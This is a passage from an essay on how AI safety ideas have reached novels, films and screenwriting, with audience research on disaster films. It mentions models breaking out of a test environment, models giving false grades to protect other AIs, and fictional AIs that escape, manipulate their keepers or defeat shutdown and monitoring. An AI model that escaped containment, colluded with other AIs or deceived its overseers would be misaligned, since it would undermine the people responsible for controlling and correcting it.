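The advice that Olsberg can say definitely affected *Virtua* came from people who read the draft. Jerry starts talking to Juna before Mental Systems has launched Virtua. One reader asked whether Virtua therefore already had some limited connection to the outside world, perhaps through the chat service. Another thought that an AI with access to the chat service should have been able to get onto the internet and back itself up there, for example by tricking an employee, and assumed that Olsberg had left the gap on purpose.

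Olsberg replied that he hadn't thought through how the contact could have happened and that readers could regard this as a logical flaw. Someone else had just made the same objection, and their discussion had given him a possible explanation, which he planned to put into a revised version.

These readers were looking for better moves for the AI, and they found one that an experienced novelist with a doctorate in the subject had missed. The flaw is easy to fix. Mental Systems could be testing Virtua on a few unsuspecting members of the public, with a filter that blocks everything except plain conversation. Jerry would then be Virtua's only means of acting outside the building, which would explain why it takes so much trouble over him. After the OpenAI incident of July 2026, readers would be even less likely to forgive the original version.

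When the final English version was ready, Olsberg thanked everyone who had helped him improve it and said that he had named some of them in the book. In a note at the top of *A Friendly Face*, von Wendt reports that the team extended a conversation because of Kokotajlo's comment. Both are acknowledgements, but the advisers were helping to fix stories that already existed and hadn't supplied the ideas for them.

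Olsberg was less willing to change the book's message. A reader objected that the book's most reasonable characters call alignment unsolvable, and thought this was a poor way to teach the subject. Olsberg granted the point but said he had made the book pessimistic on purpose. He doubts that anyone can prove an uncontrollable AI safe, and thinks not building one would be much easier. When the reader suggested adding a note that the situation was less hopeless than it looked, he replied that he had given his own view in the epilogue.

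Olsberg keeps most of the argument in the afterword to *Virtua*. On his website, he calls the novel a serious warning as well as an entertaining read, but he told Heil that its main purpose was to entertain and that he wouldn't regard it as educational material. The afterword lets him make his case to interested readers without having a character deliver it as a speech.

*Virtua* still contains plenty of theory. One LessWrong reader enjoyed how many AI safety ideas it mentioned and how casually the characters treated them. This reader had recommended Gwern's story about an AI takeover to people, but they skimmed a little of it and gave up. *Virtua* seemed to this reader a better choice for people curious about the subject but not ready for the technical side.

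The novel could also reach people who had never heard of LessWrong. Olsberg self-published the English version through Amazon, but the trade publisher Aufbau released the German edition, Olsberg (2023), *Virtua*, as a €14 paperback.

Researchers have since started asking the novelist Karl von Wendt for his opinion. In *Let's Talk AI*, Steffen, Lee and Steffen (2025) looked back on conversations with more than 30 AI experts, and the series includes a conversation with him, *Let's Talk AI with Science Fiction Author Karl von Wendt* (von Wendt and Steffen, 2026).

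### Researchers who write their own fiction

Max Harms follows his own advice, but he came to AI safety by a different route from Olsberg. He discovered it through Yudkowsky's technical writing and knew the theory before he wrote novels about it. *Red Heart* is his fourth published novel and his first since 2018. Harms says that in the years between, writing about AI stopped feeling like a theoretical exercise and became an attempt to predict where the world would be in a few years.

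His earlier novel *Crystal Society* breaks the rule about robots but follows the one about hatred. Several artificial minds, each with its own goal, share one robot body. The narrator's goal is for people to know and admire it. It doesn't love or hate them, but it has a strong reason to study them and to lie when the truth would make it less popular. Because charm serves its goal, Harms can give it a charming voice without making it human. It starts out in a laboratory, where its makers can still stop it despite its cleverness.

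In *Red Heart*, Harms writes about an AI trained to be corrigible, meaning that it should accept correction and help people stay in control of it. Harms researches corrigibility and put some of his own work into the book. The AI's motive is almost the reverse of the shipping agent's, since it isn't supposed to mind being shut down. The premise can still make a good thriller, because an obedient superintelligence is only as safe as whoever gives it orders, and everyone in the story has a reason to want that control.

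Harms also enjoys writing characters whose views he rejects. *Red Heart* includes several kinds of Chinese communists, and he doesn't stop the story to refute them. This is close to Card's advice about being fair to the other side. Harms doubts that he has written the great AI novel he hopes somebody will write.

Harms already believed what the advisers believe, so his novels can't show whether their arguments persuade other writers. He may also have worked out some of his rules for authors while writing *Red Heart*. The novels are better evidence that a writer can follow the rules and still sustain a plot for several hundred pages.

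Richard Ngo was an AI researcher when he wrote *The King and the Golem*, which won Sasi's contest. Entering the contest would count as contact with the advice for an outsider, but Ngo hardly needed a list to learn about orthogonality. His fable also depends very little on the usual rules. The king can't find good enough grounds for trusting the golem, and he would have much the same problem with a human minister. The golem's motive matters because the king can't be sure of it, so Ngo doesn't have to give the golem a hostile goal or make it a brilliant strategist.

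Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, has written at least two stories about how AI might soon destroy humanity. *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) opens with a narrator who finds people hopelessly self-absorbed, because the characters they imagine, from gods and aliens to the Lion King, all think like humans of the time. Armstrong made the same complaint about films. Growiec neatly puts this rule about fiction into the fiction itself by giving the complaint to a character, but he is another academic writing to warn readers.

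Jenny Williams has a more conventional literary background, with a master's degree in fiction and a novel, *The Atlas of Forgotten Places*, published by St. Martin's Press. She also spent more than eight years at Microsoft and Google, six of them working on inclusive design and AI ethics, and is a founding member of the AI Safety Fiction Collective. Her novelette about an AI catastrophe, "A Short Future History of Whales", appeared in the science fiction magazine *Analog*.

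Williams has contact with the field, but she may have had the idea for the whales before she met anyone from it. Her time in the industry could explain her interest just as well. Still, a professional magazine published the story, so at least one editor outside AI safety thought paying readers would want it.

### Novelists without a tie to the field

Some novelists have reached similar ideas without any known help from AI safety writers. In Deutsche Telekom's *AI creates space for empathy* (2018), the German thriller writer Frank Schätzing said his biggest fear about AI was that it would become smarter than people and not act in their interest. He added that a self-aware machine wouldn't necessarily be bad. Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* had come out four years earlier, so Schätzing could have picked up the idea from a newspaper.

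The plot of Hannig's *Pantopia* comes closer to following the advice. Two programmers write software to beat the stock market, and a mistake in the code turns it into the first strong AI. The AI, Einbug, soon realizes that it has to change the world to survive. With the programmers, it sets out to found a world republic, abolish nation states and secure human rights for everyone.

Theresa Hannig's machine Einbug has goals that nobody meant to give it, and it seeks political power in order to survive. This is an example of instrumental convergence, though in her story the result is happy. If Hannig learned the idea from AI safety writers, she accepted their premise but rejected their usual conclusion. The resemblance alone can't settle whether she learned it from them, since a machine that wants to survive is among the oldest ideas in the genre.

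Daniel Kalla, an emergency doctor in Vancouver, was used to drawing on his own expertise for his medical thrillers, but he had to learn about AI to write *The Deepest Fake*. *How a Deepfake Thriller Taught Me to Write Realistic AI* describes his research and mistakes but doesn't name anyone he consulted. Most of his tips would suit a thriller about any new technology. He recommends focusing on how the technology affects people, limiting jargon and having characters explain the science to one another.

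Kalla's view of the villain differs most from the safety advice. He writes that technology may supply the means for a crime, but "it's rarely the motive or the killer", and he thinks it makes a good red herring. In a misalignment plot, the machine's goal is the motive, so a detective who looked for a human culprit would be misled. A deepfake that ruins somebody's life has usually done what its user wanted, as has a killer drone. On Kalla's description, *The Deepest Fake* isn't an example of a novelist taking up the advice, though it may be a realistic thriller about AI.

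Kalla also warns writers not to chase headlines, because a breakthrough will seem old by the time the book comes out. Harms instead wants fiction about the systems that exist now, and both have a point. One of Kalla's characters explains that generative AI only simulates intelligence and, unlike a true general intelligence, has no agency. For years that would have sounded sensible, but a reader who has left an AI agent to do a day's programming may now wonder when the book is set. Avoiding headlines didn't keep the line from dating, because general statements about what AI can't do become outdated as quickly as product names.

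### What writing guides recommend

Beginners are more likely to come across advice about AI in a writing magazine or a course than on LessWrong. In *How to Write Science Fiction in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for the book review magazine Kirkus, Chelsea Ennen warns that if a far-future ChatGPT has an independent personality, a knowledgeable reader will wonder when that happened. A writer has to prepare readers for it, as for artificial gravity on a spaceship. Yudkowsky asked for much the same when he insisted on cause and effect.

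Ennen wants an explanation of how the machine became a person, but the safety advisers would also ask what it is trying to do. Her guide has no advice about goals or how a helpful system might turn dangerous. Her last suggestion is to forget the facts altogether if they get in the way. Harms wouldn't forbid that, as long as readers can tell that the author is no longer being realistic.

The writing school The Novelry brought in S.J. Bennett, who studies the ethics of data, and Aditi Surana, a design researcher, for a workshop. The writing coach Katalina Watt drew on it for her guide, *AI in Fiction* (Watt, 2025). Bennett and Surana asked writers why they were making an AI human at all, and criticised stories that cast AI only as a servant, an enemy or a saviour. Bennett still thinks a villainous AI can be fun "in a camp way", and the guide gives the killer doll in *M3GAN* as an example.

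Armstrong and Javorsky could have asked the same question about human-like machines, but their reason would have been that a machine with human motives gives people the wrong idea of the danger. Bennett and Surana are more interested in what the human shape hides, such as the workers behind "automated" services, or in a director's assumptions about women and race. The guide criticises *Ex Machina* on those grounds, whereas a safety adviser would probably be more interested in why the robot wants to escape.

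| | AI safety advisers | Kalla | Ennen | Watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger comes from | The machine's own goal | People who use the machine | The author decides | Bias, hidden labour and companies' interests |
| Human-like AI | Avoid it or explain it | Characters deny that today's AI can think | Explain how it came about | Ask why you want it |
| Technical facts | Get them right, or make departures clear | Keep them plausible and brief | Understand them or ignore them | Define what you mean by AI |

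None of the three guides covers the idea that a machine might resist shutdown to finish a harmless job. The Novelry's workshop suggests that this has more to do with whom writing teachers know than with any dislike of experts. Watt's guests studied ethics and design, and they gave good advice on both. In one of their exercises, writers consider how an AI detective would solve crimes. With a safety researcher in the room, somebody might have asked what the detective would do if it earned points for every case it closed.

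## Has the advice reached film and television?

A novelist can change a machine's motive alone, but a screenwriter needs approval from other writers, a director and whoever is funding the production. Suzy Shepherd's short *Writing Doom*, the film with the clearest tie to AI safety, is a comedy about this difficulty.

### The writers' room in *Writing Doom*

The film follows the writers of a British television drama about the intelligence services dealing with new technologies. The network's executives want the villain of the sixth season to be an artificial superintelligence. Jerry, a veteran writer, thinks this is silly. Max, who joined the writers because viewers loved his fan fiction, is doing a PhD in machine learning. Gail is the show's technology consultant.

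The writers first suggest villains they already know how to write, such as chatbots that take people's jobs, criminals who misuse AI, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Max rejects these because none of them is a superintelligence. He says the executives want a story in which the bad guy is the intelligence itself, not the person using it. Killer drones and deepfakes don't count as misalignment plots for the same reason.

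Somebody then objects that a machine can't want anything. Max answers with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, whose makers trained it to increase its chance of winning. A far more capable program with that aim could take over the world's computers and electricity to learn more chess, and it would never finish, because there are more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. Hospitals would lose power and millions would starve. Kinder goals would be no better. A machine built to cure cancer might seize the same computers to test every drug, and one built to increase happiness, defined as dopamine, might cage a trillion rats and feed them heroin.

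Gail deals with the objection that a machine can't be evil. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam doesn't hate the ants in the valley, but floods their nest anyway.

The chess, cancer and happiness plots are all literal-wish stories, and one of the writers compares the AI to a genie. But when a colleague proposes simply telling the AI to follow human values, Max explains that developers don't really tell such a system anything. They watch it in training and give it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so it could seem to share their values without doing so. This moves the conversation from badly worded wishes to learned goals, the step *AI Fables* called for in a story.

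The others keep looking for a way to save humanity, and Max and Gail help to knock each one down.

| Proposed way out | Why the writers drop it |
|---|---|
| It's clever, so it will know what we meant | People know that sex evolved to produce children, and they use condoms anyway |
| Watch for suspicious behaviour | A five-year-old who inherits a company can't spot the crooked manager, who behaves well while on trial and allows ice cream for dinner |
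| Keep it underground with no internet | Neanderthals couldn't hold Einstein prisoner for long, and companies are already putting their models online |
| Ask it to accept a better goal | Gandhi wouldn't take a pill that made him want to kill people |
| Change its code by force | It has copied itself onto a million hard drives |
| Switch off the power everywhere | The whole world would have to agree to sit in the dark to fight an enemy nobody can see |

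The last three come from a game the writers use to develop stories, in which they split into a human team and an AI team and trade moves. This is a livelier way to check a plot for better moves, because one team wants the AI to win. Real writers could play the same game and get a different result, since the AI team wins here mainly by assuming that its AI is far cleverer than everyone and has had time to prepare. If the AI had only one copy of itself and a week's head start, some of the human moves would work.

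Jerry gets annoyed that the AI team keeps winning by saying that it is smarter. He wants to hear how the machine would kill everybody, but Max doesn't know. When Max plays Stockfish, he can't predict its moves either, only that he will lose. Yudkowsky made this point about Deep Blue. It is a good argument about who would win, but Jerry can't write a scene from it.

In *Writing Doom*, a blog post about the film, Pluimers (2025) reproduces a viewer's suggestion for a scene. Max writes down one way of killing everyone and passes it to Gail, who has promised never to reveal it. She reads it and is horrified, because it would work. Jerry then has to stop a plan he hasn't seen, and a superintelligence could think of a better one. Gail's face would convince the audience that the plan works, so the scriptwriter wouldn't have to invent one.

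By the end, Max has worked out that the assignment conflicts with what a series needs, which is an enemy the heroes can defeat after a season of struggle. Audiences have learned from Western stories to expect that every fight can be won, though in reality people sometimes just lose. One writer offers to give the AI an off switch and send the heroes up a tower. Jerry phones the producers instead, and comes back with the message "drop the 'super.' Just do a normal AI story."

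Max then suggests moving the series to the present and making it about preventing superintelligence. The heroes could try to stop an arms race, gain time for research and negotiate international rules. This is a good political drama, and it solves the problem in the same way as a story about an engineer who wants to stop a project, but it removes the executives' villain.

The writers might not have to give it up now. In 2024, one of them could dismiss chatbots as "token predictors", and Gail could say that AI systems didn't yet work very well when acting on their own online. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Max's present-day season could include an AI that escapes, causes serious trouble and is still weak enough for people to beat.

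### Who influenced Shepherd, and who watched

*Writing Doom* won the Future of Life Institute's contest, so Shepherd certainly had contact with advice. A trace of it also appears in the dialogue, where Max sums up the danger with the warning from the institute's brief that people should expect to "lose control by default". Shepherd could have picked up the phrase elsewhere, since it is common among AI safety writers, but probably not from outside the field.

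The brief doesn't account for why the film is funny, though, or why it works better than a lecture. In *A Friendly Face*, the safety team explains the theory to a manager who mostly listens. Shepherd's characters have a season to plan, and each explanation gets in the way of somebody's idea. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the contest judges noticed that she had also replaced the usual paperclip-obsessed machine with a chess-obsessed one. Audiences already know that chess programs beat people.

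Shepherd talked about humour, concise writing and getting feedback in the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), a podcast interview from two weeks after *Writing Doom* appeared on YouTube. If the average viewer watched a third of the film, people have spent about 76,000 hours watching it.

Some viewers already knew the arguments. The comments that Pluimers selected include one from somebody who had worked on machine learning since long before language models became popular, one from a student of the subject, and one recommending Bostrom's book. A blogger's favourite comments are not a representative sample of half a million viewers, but they suggest that not every view came from a newcomer.

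Shepherd has since made another short, *Seat at the Table*, about a girl called Eva who visits her father's AI company. Eva meets Liam, the company's main AI system, and imagines it as a polite, precocious child. Meanwhile, the company's co-founder says the latest version is too dangerous to release. In a forum post of the same name, Shepherd says she wrote the film for people who know fairly little about AI.

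The child on screen is Eva's idea of the AI, so the film only seems to break the rule about human-like machines. It can give an actor something to play without claiming that the machine is like a child inside. Vinge also thought that authors could show superhuman characters as children, but for a different reason. There is no sign that Shepherd took the idea from him.

Most of the advice to writers is about making the danger believable. Shepherd could already do that, but she had trouble making a film she wanted to finish. Her early drafts concentrated on the risks, and she got into "a real tangle" with them. She resolved this by remembering that AI had attracted her because it was interesting as well as important, and by putting a sense of wonder into the script. She also thinks that AI stories, including hers, tend to be gloomy enough to discourage people from doing anything. Cheerful visions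 of the future have almost no effect on her either, so she wants her next project to make prevention "sexy".

### Alignment

Hollywood's nearest equivalent is *Alignment*, a thriller that takes its title from the field. Natan Dotan, a new screenwriter, sold the script in December 2024 after a bidding war. TheWrap's *Fifth Season, Makeready Acquire AI Spec Script 'Alignment' in 7-Figure Deal* gives the price as $1.25 million, rising to $3 million if the film is made. Dotan wrote it on spec, meaning without a commission, and such prices for spec scripts are now rare. Film Stories' article *Alignment* compares the sale to the boom of the 1990s, when Joe Eszterhas got $3 million for *Basic Instinct*.

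In the script, a technology company's newest AI model starts manipulating global markets and provoking international conflict. A principled board member and an engineer who is out of his depth must persuade their profit-obsessed colleagues to shut it down before it causes a catastrophe.

The buyers moved quickly at first, choosing Joe Wright, the director of *Atonement*, by February 2025, according to ThePrint's *‘Pride and Prejudice’ director Joe Wright to direct AI thriller ‘Alignment’* (2025). He beat about half a dozen other directors to the job, and Dark Horizons' *Joe Wright To Helm AI Thriller “Alignment”* reported that the producers would fast-track the film. It is unclear how far the film has progressed since then.

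As announced, *Alignment* follows much of the advice. The machine does its damage without a body, the main conflict is between people in an office, and the central decision is whether to switch the machine off. But the announcements don't explain why the AI acts as it does, so we can't tell from them whether this is a misalignment plot.

Suppose the company built the model to trade, and the model bets $1 million that the price of oil will rise. It doubles its money if it is right and loses everything if it is wrong. If its forecasts are right 55% of the time, it can expect to gain $100,000. By forging a threat from one government to another, it could make the rise 95% certain and expect to gain $900,000. The model would then start a war that nobody at the company intended, as a side effect of doing its job well.

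The greedy colleagues complicate this, because once they know where the profits come from and vote to keep the model running, its owners have accepted what it is doing. Even if the model was misaligned in the first half, the villains of the second half might be human.

None of this shows that AI safety writers influenced Dotan. The title is evidence that Dotan knew the word "alignment", but by late 2024 anyone who read about AI companies in a newspaper would have come across it. Unless Dotan or the producers name an adviser, we can say only that *Alignment* resembles the advice.

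### Joseph Gordon-Levitt's *2034*

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt is directing a thriller about AI for Netflix. News of the film first came out in December 2024. In *MCU Star, Toni Collette, & 2 More Cast in Joseph Gordon-Levitt’s Netflix AI Movie*, Tomar (2026) reported in June that Toni Collette and three others had joined the cast. The film is now titled *2034*, and Rian Johnson, who made *Knives Out*, is one of its producers.

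Johnson admits that he is no AI expert. In an interview quoted in GeekTyrant's *Rian Johnson Calls Joseph Gordon-Levitt's AI Thriller 2034 a "Hell of a Movie"*, he says he was drawn to the project partly by how much Gordon-Levitt and his wife, Natasha, know about the subject. He says they "have been in the rooms and had the conversations".

The actor and filmmaker Joseph Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and was one of the directors who voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Few screenwriters have a better source on how people at an AI company behave when they disagree about danger.

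*2034* has much closer contact with the field than *Alignment* appears to have, but that doesn't show that the field's advice shaped its plot. Johnson revealed no plot details, and it isn't known whether the AI in it has a goal of its own, let alone where that goal comes from. McCauley's experience was in running a company, which could just as easily have led to a film about the people in charge.

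Gordon-Levitt's own warnings don't settle the matter. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models 'Being Trained to Hijack Your Intimacy'* (Ray, 2026) reports that he told the public to "be concerned about the people building" the technology. If a company trains a chatbot to make lonely users fall for it, and they do, the chatbot has done what the company intended. A film about that could be frightening and accurate without containing any misalignment.

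Another production, *Artificial*, is about people who are still building the dangerous thing, an approach Max would recognise. Luca Guadagnino directed the $40 million drama about OpenAI, which stars Andrew Garfield as Altman. Amazon MGM shelved it, and the distributor Neon took it on. AV Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* gives its opening date as Christmas 2026. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, describes Garfield's Altman as scheming, a role that Javorsky complained everybody gives to AI. Bogen describes the film's moral centre as Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who helped to found the company.

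### Advisers and acknowledged ideas

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was the scientific adviser on *Ex Machina*, released in Britain in January 2015. The film acknowledges his earlier book on cognition and consciousness, *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, in a scene where a character types a short program. Viewers who copied the program and ran it found that it prints the book's ISBN.

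The reference to Shanahan's book in Ex Machina shows that the film-makers knew his work on minds, but not that it shaped the robot's motive. Ava, the robot, asks what will happen to her if she fails her test and whether somebody might switch her off, and she manipulates a lonely programmer to escape. Her escape fits the argument about instrumental goals very well. But a writer doesn't need that argument to imagine a prisoner who wants to get out, and Shanahan's book is about a different question.

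In the French short film *Escape Experiment*, an AI tries to escape onto the internet in the middle of the night, and only its creator and a janitor stand in its way. The film-maker says the inspiration came from the AI-box thought experiments, in which a machine with no connection to the outside world has to talk a human guard into letting it out. Open acknowledgement like this is the strongest kind of evidence that an idea from AI safety has reached film, although the thought experiments began as arguments about safety, not as advice for screenwriters.

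The janitor is a good addition. An AI that has spent months learning to persuade its creator may know nothing about the janitor, so two humans in a locked building have a reasonable chance of surprising it.

### What screenwriters worry about instead

Working screenwriters have discussed AI without the safety writers. Episode 690 of *Scriptnotes* (June 2025), a podcast by the screenwriters John August and Craig Mazin, was about writing science fiction when daily life already feels like it. Their guest was Max Read, a journalist and screenwriter. August mentioned the forecasters' scenario *AI 2027* as the extreme end of what the next few years might bring, so it had reached at least one working screenwriter. Nobody brought up instrumental goals or any of the rules for AI plots.

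August worried mainly that he can no longer roughly guess what the world will look like in three or five years, as he could for decades, although a film may take that long to come out. The problem is severe for a film about AI. If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it has grown 64-fold in the two years since Dotan sold *Alignment*. August saw an advantage in working like the makers of *Mountainhead*, who finished their film in about three months, less than one doubling period.

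Read was less worried about being overtaken by events, since people still watch *Blade Runner* although its future never arrived. Read thought a writer who is terrified of being overtaken may have made the story too specific. Read also thought that research helps, because the average viewer is 18 months to two years behind the people at the front of a field. But a film that takes three years to make will reach viewers at least a year after they have caught up with the research.

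This is where the needs of a script conflict most with the advice from Harms, who wants fiction about the systems that exist now. A screenwriter can compromise by being precise about things that date slowly, such as a machine's reason for resisting shutdown, which doesn't depend on which model is newest. A line about what chatbots can't do may be wrong before the première. Read liked the odd, unexplained clamshell device in the horror film *It Follows*, which keeps the film from looking like any particular year. An invented model from an invented company would have the same effect.

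Mazin had a more basic objection to accuracy. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), about a man who falls in love with an operating system, anticipated today's chatbots, but Mazin said that people liked it at the time because it was a good story, and nobody cared whether it would come true. He also thought that science fiction gets too much credit for its successful predictions, since writers imagine so many futures that some are bound to come true, while others, such as flying cars and meals in a pill, still haven't.

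August felt writers have some responsibility anyway, because films inspire the people who build things. Read answered that even the clearest writer may not control what people take from a story, and cited a well-known joke in which a scientist proudly announces the Torment Nexus, from the book *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

Read's own rule for predicting the future is that it will be stupider than anyone expects. This is compatible with Armstrong's advice, though the two sound opposed, because the rule can apply to people rather than to the machine. For example, a company could release a brilliant AI for a foolish reason, such as having already booked the launch party.

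The screenwriters and the advisers largely agree that the story should be about people. August concluded that science fiction works best when it is also something else, as *Star Wars* is a western, and Read added that *Andor* drew on films about the French Resistance. The producers of *Alignment* evidently agree, since TheWrap compares it to *Margin Call*, a film about bankers, and *Contagion*. Johnson praised *2034* for testing its opinions on complicated characters, so that it isn't "just like a TED Talk about AI". For much the same reason, Sasi asked contest entrants not to moralise.

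Writers can also limit what the technology can do. Mazin admired Frank Herbert for setting *Dune* after an AI disaster led people to ban computers, which left Herbert free to write by his own rules. Vinge capped intelligence in the Zones of Thought for similar reasons. The writer of a thriller set in 2026 can't ban computers, but can limit the AI to one building, one bank account or one night.

August sometimes prefers to leave the technology out of a story altogether. Mobile phones ruined many scenes where one character had to go and find another, and now audiences also wonder why nobody has asked ChatGPT. August was thinking of setting one project in 1992 so that the characters would have to do the work themselves.

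A misalignment plot could use the question of whether one AI can be trusted to check another. The engineer in *Alignment* could show the model's trading records to a rival company's AI and ask whether anything looks wrong. It might find the forged threat in seconds. But in this year's experiments, some models gave false answers when grading other AIs, to protect behaviour they approved of, so the audience would have a new reason to worry if the second AI told the engineer that everything was fine.

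## Does a more accurate story change more minds?

Unlike Mazin, the advisers think a story's accuracy matters, for two reasons that they rarely separate. Audiences take a plausible danger more seriously, which is why the Future of Life Institute wanted realistic entries in its contest. A plausible story also leaves people with fewer false beliefs. A film could have either effect without the other, by frightening people about a danger that doesn't exist or by explaining a real one accurately without worrying them.

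### Why false stories persuade too

Harms gives five reasons why fiction can change minds better than non-fiction. Details make a story feel true. Readers argue less with a character than with an author they see as an opponent. A thriller holds their attention for 300 pages. The author can arrange the facts to suit the point, and a good joke is more memorable than a statistic.

His point about details relies on the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed claim more likely than a general one that includes it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI will cause a major blackout next year, and that one in 50 such blackouts would hit Rotterdam in February. The chance of the Rotterdam blackout is then only 0.04%, but a chapter about trams stopping in the snow will feel more believable than the general forecast.

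A novelist can add trams and snow to a false prediction as easily as to a true one. Harms admits that his reasons work equally well for falsehoods, except possibly the one about readers being less defensive. At a party, he once confidently and wrongly told somebody important that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel years earlier and remembered it as a surprising fact.

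This is why he asks authors to be accurate and to draw attention to their own uncertainty. He worries most about mistakes in the background of a story, where readers don't think to question them. Films have taught many people that a gun with a silencer is quiet, for example. He also thinks a book can help readers by getting them to consider a question for themselves, even if its own answer is wrong. These points support the claim that accurate stories mislead people less, but they give little reason to expect such stories to persuade more.

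Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has probably brought more people into AI safety than any other novel. At a 2014 reunion of people connected with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, some attendees looked for a question that would split the group in half. The first one that worked was whether they were there because of Yudkowsky's book. Harms doubts that the novel mattered more than Yudkowsky's non-fiction. The story is set in a school for wizards, so its readers did not join the field because it portrayed AI plausibly.

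### Two films that Reagan watched

People who want more fiction about AI often mention Ronald Reagan. In 1983, he saw *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary Americans before and after a nuclear war. More than 100 million people watched it, and Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Four years later, he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, the LessWrong proposal for a film about human extinction, repeats the claim that *The Day After* contributed to Reagan's change of policy.

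The diary shows that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his mind. Forum critics of the story cite *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race that describes him as very concerned about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign. The same concern motivated his missile defence plan, which he announced in March 1983, months before he saw the film. At most, *The Day After* seems to have strengthened a fear he already had.

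There is a stronger case that *WarGames* changed policy. In this film, also from 1983, a teenage hacker accidentally gets into a military computer, and its AI almost starts a world war. Many advisers would object to the ending, in which the machine gives up after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that nobody can win. According to Harms, Reagan watched the film, ordered a security review, and was told that the problem was "much worse than you think". The Department of Defense then revised its policies, and the first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed.

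Harms is retelling a well-known story, and America would surely have passed laws against hacking eventually. Still, a question, an answer and a new policy on the same subject are better evidence of a film's influence than a sad diary entry. Reagan could have experts check the film, so he didn't have to believe it. He also acted on the break-in, its most realistic part, and not on the AI.

Other politicians have reportedly responded to both kinds of film. Harms mentions that Joe Biden grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*. According to a commenter on Harms's essay, the British health secretary Matt Hancock ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of *Contagion*, whose makers had consulted epidemiologists.

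### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did to its audiences

Anecdotes about powerful people can't show how an ordinary audience reacts. The best evidence on that comes from *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a climate film with bad science. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current, and the northern hemisphere rapidly freezes. Scientists couldn't rule out the shutdown, but the sudden ice age was close to fantasy.

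*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) did the same with 1,118 people in six German cities.

| | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Norwich: concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing it in their lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |
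| Germany: climate change is very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: it is rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Germany: it is rather or very improbable | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The Norwich audience came out more worried about climate change but less sure that they would live to see it. About 44% said they would do more about it, and fewer than 5% saw no point in doing anything. The Germans also became more willing to act, although half of those who had called climate change very probable now called it only rather probable. Reusswig and colleagues suspect that these viewers had expected slow warming. When they saw an ice age instead, they may have decided that if climate change meant this, it might not happen.

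A month later, Lowe and colleagues discussed the film with 11 of the Norwich viewers. One asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day. Another thought the film would have had more impact if it had been clear how scientific it was, and complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". The second comment is only one viewer's opinion, but it supports Harms's advice to make departures from the facts clear, and suggests that doing so could make a story more persuasive as well as less misleading.

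In America, the film seems to have persuaded and misled the same people. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes national surveys taken a week before the release and about three weeks after. Leiserowitz, who ran the surveys, reports in a later article, *The Day After Tomorrow*, that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) summarises a smaller survey by Andrew Balmford and his colleagues at Cambridge with a similar result. After seeing the film, people wanted to spend more on cutting emissions but understood the science less well.

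The film appeared to make climate change more believable in America and less believable in Europe. But Leiserowitz compared American viewers with non-viewers, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to buy a ticket. Adjusting for politics and demographics, as he did, only partly solves this problem. The Germans also had little room to become more convinced, since 91% already thought climate change was probable.

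These researchers showed that a film can increase alarm while reducing understanding. But none of them compared the film with an equally exciting one that got the science right, so their results don't show whether accuracy would have made people more or less alarmed.

An inaccurate film can also change more minds by reaching more people. Leiserowitz argued in Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate* that *The Day After Tomorrow* had affected American opinion more than Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* "in terms of just pure numbers". About 10% of Americans, or roughly 29 million people, saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. If the film caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it made about 3.2 million of them concerned. A more accurate film that won over one viewer in five would need 16 million viewers to match that.

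Experts can correct some of the damage if they are ready in time. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that visits to websites about global warming rose from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two scientific institutions waited until the release date to launch their pages about the film and missed the first week of this interest. AI safety researchers could publish their explanation of the next implausible AI blockbuster while its trailers are still running.

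### Tests of stories about AI

The evidence on AI films is much thinner. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Among people who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically, 24% believed it could, compared with 19% of those who thought the depictions were unrealistic.

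That difference doesn't show that realistic films persuade people better, because someone who already expects an AI takeover may find films about one more realistic. Those who trusted what they saw on screen were also more optimistic about AI and less likely to think that it could replace human jobs. Scientific American cited the survey as showing that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI, but the results don't support a claim that strong.

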